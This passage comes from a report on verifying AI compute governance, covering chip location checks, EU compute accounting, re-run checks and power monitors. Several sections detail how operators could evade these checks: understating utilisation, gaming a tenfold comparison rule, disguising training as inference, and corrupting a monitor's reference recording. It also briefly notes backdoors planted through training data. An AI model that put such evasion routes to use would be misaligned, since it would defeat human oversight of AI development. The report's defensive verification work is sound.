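| On-site visit | High if inspectors test the chips, low if they read labels | High: travel and several days' work | High: outsiders walk through the halls |
| Remote video | Medium: a staged room or synthetic video may fool it | Moderate at first for fixed cameras, then low | Moderate |
| Random return request | High for the chips requested, because the verifier holds them | Moderate: freight, secure storage and trained staff | Moderate: chips leave, but nobody enters |
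| Delay-based location check | Good for the country, poor for the building, none for unplugged chips | Low per chip | Low |

Auditors can monitor a hall remotely with fixed video cameras that run continuously, each in view of another so that tampering shows. A certificate in each camera's hardware proves which device took the pictures. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These instructions guard against fake video, which AI can now generate live. Neither method proves that a server can compute, so video is better for confirming that nothing has changed since a proper inspection.

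In a random return request, the operator sends chips to the verifier for inspection. The verifier names a few serial numbers, and the operator has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip already in China should miss the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald want operators to use an established carrier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. But a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours, so a smuggler asked for two chips might get them back in time. A request for thirty chips within 24 hours would be much harder to meet.

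Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, but the fraction depends on the sample size. Tarnfield normally makes 340 replacements a year, so 300 requests would nearly double that number. The 26 checks that would deter illegal resale in the earlier example would add about 8%.

Delay-based checks use the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted "landmark" server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

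The operator can add delay, but then the chip fails to show that it is nearby, and the verifier should follow up. A private fibre line can make a distant chip look closer if the verifier assumes the slower speeds of ordinary internet routes. An operator might also take over a landmark server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry most about the private key. Anyone who extracted it could have another computer answer from the approved location while the real chip worked elsewhere.

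The location is also approximate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not distinguish Malaysia from Singapore, because parts of Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, are less than 20 miles from Singapore.

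Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. A rudimentary version already exists for H100s. They rate the effectiveness of delay-based checks as high, the same as on-site visits and return requests, and rate both kinds of video as medium. These ratings are their judgements, not test results. They define "medium" as leaving a sophisticated actor ways to evade the check, and the weaknesses they list for delay-based checks seem to fit "medium" better than "high".

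For Tarnfield, the cheapest sensible combination is a continuous location check on installed chips, return requests for a few stored ones, and a random visit each year to test that a sample of chips works. A chip that stops responding for a day probably needs a new cable, but any chip that hasn't responded for a month should go on the list for the next visit.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

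The United States is close to requiring some of these checks through the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the act to the annual defence bill did so on 3 December 2026, and that the act had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the tracking or monitoring requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It also calls for a rule requiring that BIS be told, after a reasonable time for repairs, of any check that fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the on-site audits need only be "periodic",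 which would allow predictable visits. The objection is fair, and the Commerce Department could address it in the rules it writes under the act.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports CSET's September conclusion that signals from the chips would be the cheapest of the bill's options.

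Nvidia's actions since then have weakened the association's case. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia is making its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates location from server data and communication delays, compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia counts 100,000 GPUs as covered, which suggests that operators can install the software on a large scale, but not that it can catch an operator who is trying to deceive it. TechRadar reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Those inspections could cover boxed chips, which the software cannot reach, if the inspectors switch them on.

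## Checking reported training compute

Once a verifier has counted Tarnfield's chips, it can calculate the most computation the chips could have done. It is harder to establish how much of that went into one model, partly because honest people disagree about what counts as part of a model's training.

### What counts as training

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider counts all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Suppose Tarnfield builds a small model and measures every step perfectly.

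| Computation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 7 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, of which Tarnfield keeps 1 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during fine-tuning | 3 × 10²³ | No |
| Experiments that failed | 3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the larger parent model from which Tarnfield distilled this one | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |

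The rows that count toward the threshold add up to 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Tarnfield has to notify the Commission. All the rows together add up to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Tarnfield published its synthetic text, the counted total would fall to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, because the Commission excludes public synthetic data, which may look the same as other public text. The highest total is about seven times the lowest, even though all three use accurate measurements.

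Some of the boundaries are vague enough to exploit. It isn't clear whether publishing the trillion tokens that Tarnfield kept would also excuse the computation spent on the nine trillion it threw away. The line between discarded data and a failed experiment is vague too. If Tarnfield generates ten trillion tokens in one batch and keeps a tenth, it must count the whole batch, but if it generates ten batches of one trillion and keeps the best, it could describe the other nine as failed experiments.

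Experts also disagree about which compute to count. Erben and colleagues would exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, whether or not the data is public. When a developer combines several existing models into a larger one, they would count only the compute of the largest, while the Commission adds up the compute of all of them. A model built from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would therefore count as about 10²⁵ FLOP under Erben and colleagues' rule and 10²⁶ FLOP under the Commission's. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute, but they have seen no sign of anyone doing this.

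The Commission also uses two definitions of training compute, so a provider can honestly report different totals for the same model in two documents. A provider working out whether its model poses systemic risk counts everything marked "yes" in the table. For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the computation that directly updated the parameters, which excludes generating synthetic text.

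The simplest remedy is to make Tarnfield file the whole table, including the rows it thinks do not count, so the verifier can apply its own reading of the rules. This would add little work, since Tarnfield needs rough figures for most of these rows anyway to run its business.

### Two formulas

The hardware formula starts from the chips:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose Tarnfield reports that it trained another model on 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 35% utilisation. The H100's exact peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which earlier examples rounded to 10¹⁵.

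20,000 × 5.18 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 45% utilisation, the result would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By understating utilisation by ten percentage points, Tarnfield would hide 10²⁵ FLOP, which is equal to the EU threshold.

The parameter formula starts from the model:

compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is why *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses a factor of two. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so the total is about six per parameter for each token. If Tarnfield's model has 400 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens, multiplying these two numbers by six also gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

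The distinction between active and total parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would then take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A verifier that counted all trillion parameters would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly accuse the developer of hiding 95% of its compute.

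The token count used to calculate compute has to include repeats. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a model trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion. A developer that entered the size of its dataset instead would understate the compute 164-fold, perhaps without meaning to.

The parameter formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, this work equals that of the model's feed-forward layers, which usually hold most of the parameters, when the passage's length in tokens is about three times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a width of 16,000, that means passages of 48,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about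 8,000 tokens, so the formula's estimate was only 6% too low.

The Commission's test for when the simple formula is safe looks like a mistake. A provider may use the formula if the model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. A model with a billion parameters would meet that condition with passages of a million tokens, for which the formula is badly inaccurate. The drafters probably meant to compare passage length with the model's width.

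### The error budget

Each input has its own honest error and its own opening for a cheat. The percentages here are illustrations.

| Input | Honest error | How a cheat could understate it | Best outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1% | Say that some of them were idle | Cloud bill, inspection |
| Time | 2% | Leave out a phase of training | Cloud bill, electricity bill |
| Peak speed | 1% | Enter the 16-bit speed for a run in 8-bit numbers, which halves it | Data sheet, training code |
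| Utilisation | 10% | Claim that the run was slow | Little |
| Active parameters | 1% | Claim that fewer parts handle each token | The model itself |
| Tokens | 2% | Count repeats once | Records committed during training |

If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the hardware formula, that is:

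√(1² + 2² + 1² + 10²) ≈ 10.3%

Nearly all of the combined error comes from utilisation. Halving the other three errors would only reduce the combined error to 10.1%. Measuring utilisation daily helps more, provided that the measurement errors are random. With 60 daily readings, the 10% error in utilisation shrinks to 1.3%, and the combined error to 2.8%.

But suppose the chips ran at 45% and Tarnfield's log shows 35% every day. Averaging doesn't correct a systematic error, so the reported total is still 22% too low. The true total is 29% higher than the reported one, just inside the Commission's 30% margin.

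Tarnfield would also have an innocent explanation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and the Commission lets them leave this repeated work out of the total. Baker and colleagues distinguish a chip's "hardware" utilisation, which includes repeated operations, from "model" utilisation, which does not. If a developer repeats everything the model does when reading a token, the chips perform eight operations for every six that count, so a truthfully reported model utilisation of 35% would appear as 47% on the chips' counters. If the counters showed 45%, a verifier would need to see the training code to know whether Tarnfield had repeated most of this work or lied about its utilisation.

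### When both estimates come from the reporter

Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates so that the regulator can compare them. Using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, they looked at 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Given that spread, some pairs probably differed by more than a factor of two, which they give elsewhere in the study as the usual maximum.

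They propose settling the difference with the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% from each of them. The mean can still be more than 18% from the true value if, for example, both estimates are much too low.

They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. This is very lenient, since a factor of ten is more than twelve standard deviations above the average they found. Twenty-three pairs are too few to show how often honest estimates differ by a factor of three or four, but a regulator should at least ask questions about a gap that large. For a finished run with good logs, the regulator should ask about a factor of 1.5.

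Under the tenfold rule, a developer can get a model at about three times the threshold past the check by falsifying only one of its estimates. Suppose a model took 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its developer reports that figure from the parameter formula but 3.2 × 10²⁴ from the hardware formula. The estimates differ by just under tenfold and their geometric mean is just under the 10²⁵ threshold, so the model passes.

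A provider that cheats carefully would falsify both the utilisation and the token count. If Tarnfield's run really reached 45% utilisation, the model was trained on about 19.2 trillion tokens, but the reported 35% and 15 trillion would still make the two formulas agree. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates cannot expose this kind of fraud, because the provider supplies all the information. They write that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

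The comparison can be weaker still, because developers often calculate utilisation from training speed. They multiply the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. If Tarnfield puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the chips, the time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. Tarnfield has then reported the same estimate twice, and a single lie about tokens makes both wrong. A verifier should therefore ask where the utilisation figure came from, and count agreement between the two estimates as evidence only if that figure came from the chips' counters.

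Even so, the cheat carries some risk. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself, so it could detect a false parameter count. A false token count has to match the data report and any logs that Tarnfield committed to during training. Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the Commission demand the documents behind each input, as Mondaq notes. Asking for the two estimates takes little effort and will catch careless mistakes, but it mostly helps the verifier decide which documents to request next.

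### Records kept by others

If Tarnfield had rented its 20,000 H100s, the cloud company's bill would show 28.8 million chip-hours. Tarnfield couldn't understate the number of chips or the length of the run without the cloud company's help. The bill would not show utilisation, though. Those chip-hours yield 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 6.2 × 10²⁵ at 60%, so the bill is consistent with both Tarnfield's false figure and the true one.

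Avellar and Grunewald propose regular audits of such records for export control. Each cloud company would collect its allocation logs and bills, calculate the FLOP it had supplied to each large customer, and check the sum against all the chip-hours it had billed. It would report twice a year. If the company couldn't measure utilisation, it would infer it from power use or assume a default. A default of 40% would put Tarnfield's run at 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether or not Tarnfield was honest.

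Avellar and Grunewald call the method novel and rate its effectiveness as medium. They want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could split its work among several clouds so that none of them sees a large run. BIS's new export rule, which depends on computing power rather than accumulated FLOP, does not provide for this kind of audit.

Cloud records are least useful where the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and Tarnfield owns its data centres, so it has no cloud bill. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that the EU's legal authority to demand their customers' records is unclear. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures. That seems worth doing now, because it takes an honest developer little effort and the AI Office could spend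 more of its time on developers that decline.

Electricity use is further evidence of training compute. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 assumed earlier, Tarnfield's run would have used about 40 gigawatt-hours. The electricity company's bill is better evidence than Tarnfield's statement, but it covers the whole site and, like a cloud bill, mainly confirms how many chips were used and for how long.

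Estimating FLOP from energy use is harder. Ansari expects only approximate figures, and notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could usually tell from simulated power readings that training had taken place, but this does not show how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) reports that most models relating power to computation rely on data from cooperative conditions. It instead derives an upper limit on the computation that an operator could hide behind a given power record. An upper limit is more useful to a verifier than a best guess, because an operator who is cheating will try to behave atypically.

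The third outside check is the model's performance. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a verifier should investigate further if a model does far better on tests than expected from its declared compute. The verifier needs no cooperation beyond access to the model. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models whose declared compute is well below the threshold.

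Testing a model can reveal only large lies about its training compute. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, 28% more compute reduces a language model's prediction error by only about 1%, so nobody could tell Tarnfield's 4.6 × 10²⁵ from 3.6 × 10²⁵ by testing the model. Better methods can also raise scores with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. A model that performs surprisingly well for its reported compute may therefore have been trained with better methods, even if the report is accurate.

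### Making the chip-hours add up

The checks so far cover one model at a time. In compute accounting, the verifier adds up all the jobs a reporter has declared and checks whether they account for nearly all the work the reporter's chips could have done. Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do this, all of which assume the verifier has separately confirmed that the declared jobs took place.

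**Option A assumes efficient work.** The verifier compares the chip-hours Tarnfield used with the chip-hours the declared jobs would need if run efficiently. Suppose the verifier counts 45% utilization as efficient. The declared 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then need 22.4 million chip-hours, but the chips were active for 28.8 million. Tarnfield has to explain the other 6.4 million, because it might have trained the declared model in 47 days and used the remaining 13 to train a secret model with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

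This takes away much of the benefit of claiming a low utilisation, because declaring less computation leaves Tarnfield with more unexplained chip-hours. But if Tarnfield were honest and its engineers had only managed 35%, it would have the same 6.4 million hours to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what developers achieve in practice and helping slower ones to catch up, though rival states may not want to give each other that help. Utilisation also ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, so a cheat could declare jobs that normally have low utilisation. The verifier would need a separate assumption for each kind of job.

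**Option B is to measure the operations.** The verifier uses power readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed and compares the estimate with the declared total. Repeated work complicates the comparison. If the verifier allows for a full repeat, it will accept 4.8 × 10²⁵ measured operations for 3.6 × 10²⁵ declared ones, so a developer that repeats nothing can hide 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier allows for no repeats, honest developers have to train less efficiently to comply. This option suits inference better, when a finished model answers users, because chips normally don't repeat work then.

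The number of operations per unit of energy also depends on the kind of work and even on the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues describe how a reporter could hide work by misstating which jobs the servers ran. Suppose the power reading from one server fits either 100 units of job X or 200 of job Y, and the reading from a second server fits either 200 of X or 100 of Y. The reporter declares 100 units of X on the first server and 100 of Y on the second, when they really did 200 of Y and 200 of X. The declaration matches both readings but leaves out half the work. To prevent this, the verifier could accept only the explanation with the most work that fits the readings.

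**Option C** is to match patterns of power use and data traffic, which differ between jobs. The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained only if its pattern fits a declared job. This avoids guessing utilisation, but a cheat might find a way to finish the declared job in fewer chip-hours and imitate its pattern during the remaining chip-hours. Baker and colleagues call for research on whether that is possible.

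How closely the accounts must balance depends on what a cheater could do with the unexplained chip time. About 800 H100s could train a secret model at the EU threshold in a year, so the declared jobs would have to explain more than 99% of the Tarnfield fleet's time. Option A can't be that precise, because assuming 41% utilization when the true figure is 40% already puts the accounts off by 2.4%. Idle time and the jobs of customers who rent Tarnfield's chips add further gaps.

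A secret run as large as Tarnfield's main model would be much harder to hide, because it would need nearly 13% of the fleet's time for the year. To detect smaller runs, the verifier needs a better utilisation figure than Tarnfield's own or an industry average. It could get one by timing a sample of the declared training on the same type of chip.

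## Checking what the chips actually ran

Inspections, cloud bills and electricity records can show how many chips Tarnfield used and for how long. But the chips could have spent some of that time on something other than the declared training. A verifier can test the declaration by repeating a small part of the training. It can also take measurements from the chips while they run to look for signs of undeclared training.

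### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit proposed in 2023 combining re-running with the chip snapshots described earlier. A large model's parameters, or weights, don't fit in one chip's memory, so each snapshot captures only the piece that its chip holds. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly pause the chip, copy that piece to the operator's storage, and record its hash.

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a piece of the weights alone, so the developer also keeps a training transcript. This contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints. For every snapshot that inspectors find on a sampled chip, Tarnfield would have to produce the transcript of a run that produces it. Weights have so many possible values that two different runs are extremely unlikely to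 produce the same snapshot. If inspectors found a snapshot of a secret model, Tarnfield would have to hand over the secret run's transcript, invent a false one, or admit that it had none.

The basic test of a transcript comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which aimed to let developers prove that they had trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the data the transcript lists for that segment, and compares the result with the later one. If they match, the developer probably did the work it declared for that segment.

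Shavit adds rules that make a transcript harder to fake. Every run must start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short declared number, so a developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones. The developer must also commit to its settings and data before training, when it doesn't yet know what weights will result. Committing to the data in advance is difficult for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until training starts. The developer could at least commit to each batch of attempts as the model produces it.

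The snapshots have practical problems too. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to identify which jobs to record. He would therefore exempt some chips at first and press operators to enrol more over time. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

### What re-running costs

Suppose a transcript has 10,000 equal segments, of which 1% are false. If the verifier re-runs 300 segments chosen at random, it uses 3% of the original training compute and has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, by the same formula as for sampling chips. This assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs.

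Tarnfield's run uses 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Each segment covers about nine minutes of it, so rerunning 300 segments would take 864,000 chip-hours, or 36 days for a verifier with 1,000 H100s.

Longer segments save storage but require far more compute to check. The figures in the table are for a case where 1% of segments are false, the verifier wants a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, and each checkpoint takes 5 terabytes, which is plausible for a model with 400 billion parameters.

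| Segments in the transcript | Segments to re-run | Share of training compute | Storage for checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 | 26% | 5 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 50 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 500 petabytes |

Developers are unlikely to accept the first row. Shavit thinks they would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and warns that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply.

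If only one of 10,000 segments is false, re-running 300 at random has just a 3% chance of including it. Missing it may not matter for a compute total, but it can matter for what the model learned. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. To help catch such segments, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds checks that take little compute and cover every segment, such as whether the weights moved unusually far.

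Timing the re-runs also gives the verifier the independent utilisation figure that compute accounting needs. If the same type of chip in the same arrangement reaches 45% utilisation instead of the declared 35%, it finishes an 8.6-minute segment in 6.7 minutes, and Tarnfield has to explain the other 1.9 minutes.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* calculates from measurements on Nvidia A100s that power readings alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepts the paper's other restrictions, the amount of hidden work that can't be ruled out falls to 5.9%. For Tarnfield's fleet that is still 5,900 H100-equivalents, about seven times the limit of 800 suggested earlier.

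### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round almost every result, so the order of a sum can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders.

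Even the same machine can give different results on different days. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trace this to software that runs quick speed tests to choose the fastest method for each calculation. Each training step builds on the last, so the differences add up. *Proof-of-Learning* reports large errors when somebody repeats a whole run, even with the same data, settings and starting weights. The verifier avoids most of this error by re-running short segments from the developer's own checkpoints.

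It still needs an acceptance distance, the largest gap it will accept between the declared weights and the re-run weights. *Proof-of-Learning* puts this distance above the largest error an honest run would produce and below the distance between two separately trained models. That can leave a wide range to choose from.

*SciCheck* (2026) ties the distance more closely to honest error. It divides the gap at the end of a segment by the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

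error = distance from re-run result to declared result ÷ distance from starting weights to re-run result

If the weights moved 50 units and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 0.2%. To set a threshold, the verifier first measures this error on a training run of its own and multiplies the largest error it finds by a safety margin. If the largest error is 0.1% and the margin is three, it would accept anything below 0.3%, so this segment would pass. The verifier should use the same types of chip in its own run as in the real check, or it may mistake a difference between chips for fraud.

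The margin has to allow for the number of segments, because *SciCheck* rejects the run if any segment fails. If one honest segment in 1,000 exceeds the distance, a check of 300 segments rejects an honest developer 26% of the time. The verifier should repeat a failed segment on a second machine before drawing a conclusion.

Suliman and colleagues argue that false transcripts have passed published tests because the acceptance distances were too loose. They measured honest errors for several kinds of model and found that the errors of known forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier that allows no more than the honest error would therefore catch them. This result covers only forgeries that researchers have tried. Suliman and colleagues suspect that an exact forgery with valid data may be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

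Baluta and colleagues would accept no error at all. Suliman and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware and software. Shavit writes that a developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing every test it will face, and that verifiers can keep some of the tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### Making re-runs exact

Some recent work reduces how much difference between results a verifier must allow, while letting developers keep their usual software. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each operation, such as one matrix multiplication, based on rounding theory and measured errors. When two results disagree, the parties trace the disagreement to a single operation and recheck only that. *OVIG* (2026) repeats a segment of the computation on another device, keeping everything else fixed, so the verifier has to allow only for differences between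 devices.

Other researchers try to eliminate the differences that arise when honest training is repeated on different hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) exactly reproduced training across three types of Nvidia GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and shares some of its rounding decisions with the auditor. Their largest model had 117 million parameters.

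Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn have since trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters that anyone can check bit for bit. Their software does every sum in a fixed order, rounds the same way everywhere, and produces the same random numbers on CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. An auditor can repeat one step of the cluster's work on a single consumer machine, and many auditors together could cover the whole run. They don't need an acceptance distance, because a single mismatched bit shows that something differs.

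The fixed order is somewhat slower, and Tarnfield would have to use such software from the first day of training. Its model is also about 250 times larger. Some evidence suggests that exact repetition can work at that scale, at least for inference. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little slowdown. If the slowdown is similar for training, a treaty could require repeatable software for all new large runs and keep acceptance distances for older ones.

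### Telling training from inference

Re-running checks only the work that Tarnfield declared. To detect undeclared training, a verifier has to watch the chips, and measuring their electricity use can help. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. Scher and Thiergart note that this synchronised activity made power use jump by tens of megawatts while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Chips that answer users don't need to synchronise in this way.

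In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The chip's weight updates were especially easy to recognise.

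They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference, testing the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training without a probe. They used telemetry that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, and read it once a second. In 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their detector recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises that it had not seen before. The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted work, so one round of checks on a fleet of 100,000 chips, all doing permitted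 work, would flag about 3,000 of them.

Telemetry costs less and covers more kinds of chip, but the operator's own software reads it and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent this. The operator can't alter readings from a probe that the verifier owns and guards, so those readings are better evidence when the operator controls the building. Telemetry is more useful to a cloud company that wants to check its own customers.

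A single meter for a whole building would be simpler than a probe on every chip. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. The detection rates need to be measured in a real data centre before anyone relies on them. The meter also responds to any other work with a rhythm similar to that of training.

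### One alarm in 8.8 hours

These detectors learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the current while the chip does its declared work, and later flags any current that looks different. The verifier therefore doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise forbidden work.

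The experiment used one H200, a small model with 168 million parameters, and 23.4 hours of recordings. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is an excellent result for one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took an inspector 20 minutes, the verifier would need about 3,700 inspectors on duty day and night.

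The true rate could be very different, because this estimate is based on a single alarm, which came while the chip was idle. The monitor raised no alarms during active inference, but it observed less than half an hour of it. Kimpson calculates that the data are still compatible with up to 6.3 alarms an hour for a busy chip, or 630,000 an hour for the fleet.

The verifier could instead look for many alarms at once, because large training runs use many chips together. Among 1,000 linked chips, the measured rate gives about two false alarms a minute. The verifier could act only on 20 or more alarms in the same minute. Independent false alarms would almost never reach that number, while a hidden run on 800 of the chips should set off hundreds. But the false alarms may not be independent, since a software update could change the current of every chip at once. Smaller hidden runs could also set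 off fewer than 20 alarms a minute.

The verifier could also respond to an alarm automatically, by requesting the records of the work declared for the minutes it covers and re-running a sample of that work. Inspectors would then handle only the cases where the re-run failed. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be AI work. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work.

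### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor's reference is a set of recordings of declared work. The monitor uses some of them to learn what that work looks like and others to set the alarm threshold. If a declared task is missing from both groups, the mistake is obvious because the monitor raises alarms when that task runs. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time.

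Training in the reference recording does more damage because nobody notices it. If an operator trains a model while the verifier is making that recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal or set its threshold too high, and either error makes it less sensitive. Declared work sets off no more alarms than before, so the monitor appears to the verifier to work well.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings used to set the monitor's threshold included the idle chip, but the recordings used to train the monitor did not. The monitor therefore treated idle time as unusual and raised its threshold high enough to accept it. It then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

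A verifier can look for such failures by running a positive control, a job it knows to be training, and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the one with the wrong threshold flagged 0.17% of it, so one control run would have revealed the error.

A monitor can pass this test and still miss disguised training. When the recordings used to set the threshold included a small amount of training, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed a disguised run entirely. Ordinary training differs so much from inference that even an insensitive monitor can detect it. The verifier also needs controls that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might.

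The verifier should also control how the operator makes the recordings, for example by wiping the server and loading software that both sides have inspected. The recordings should come from several days, because a reference from one short session flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

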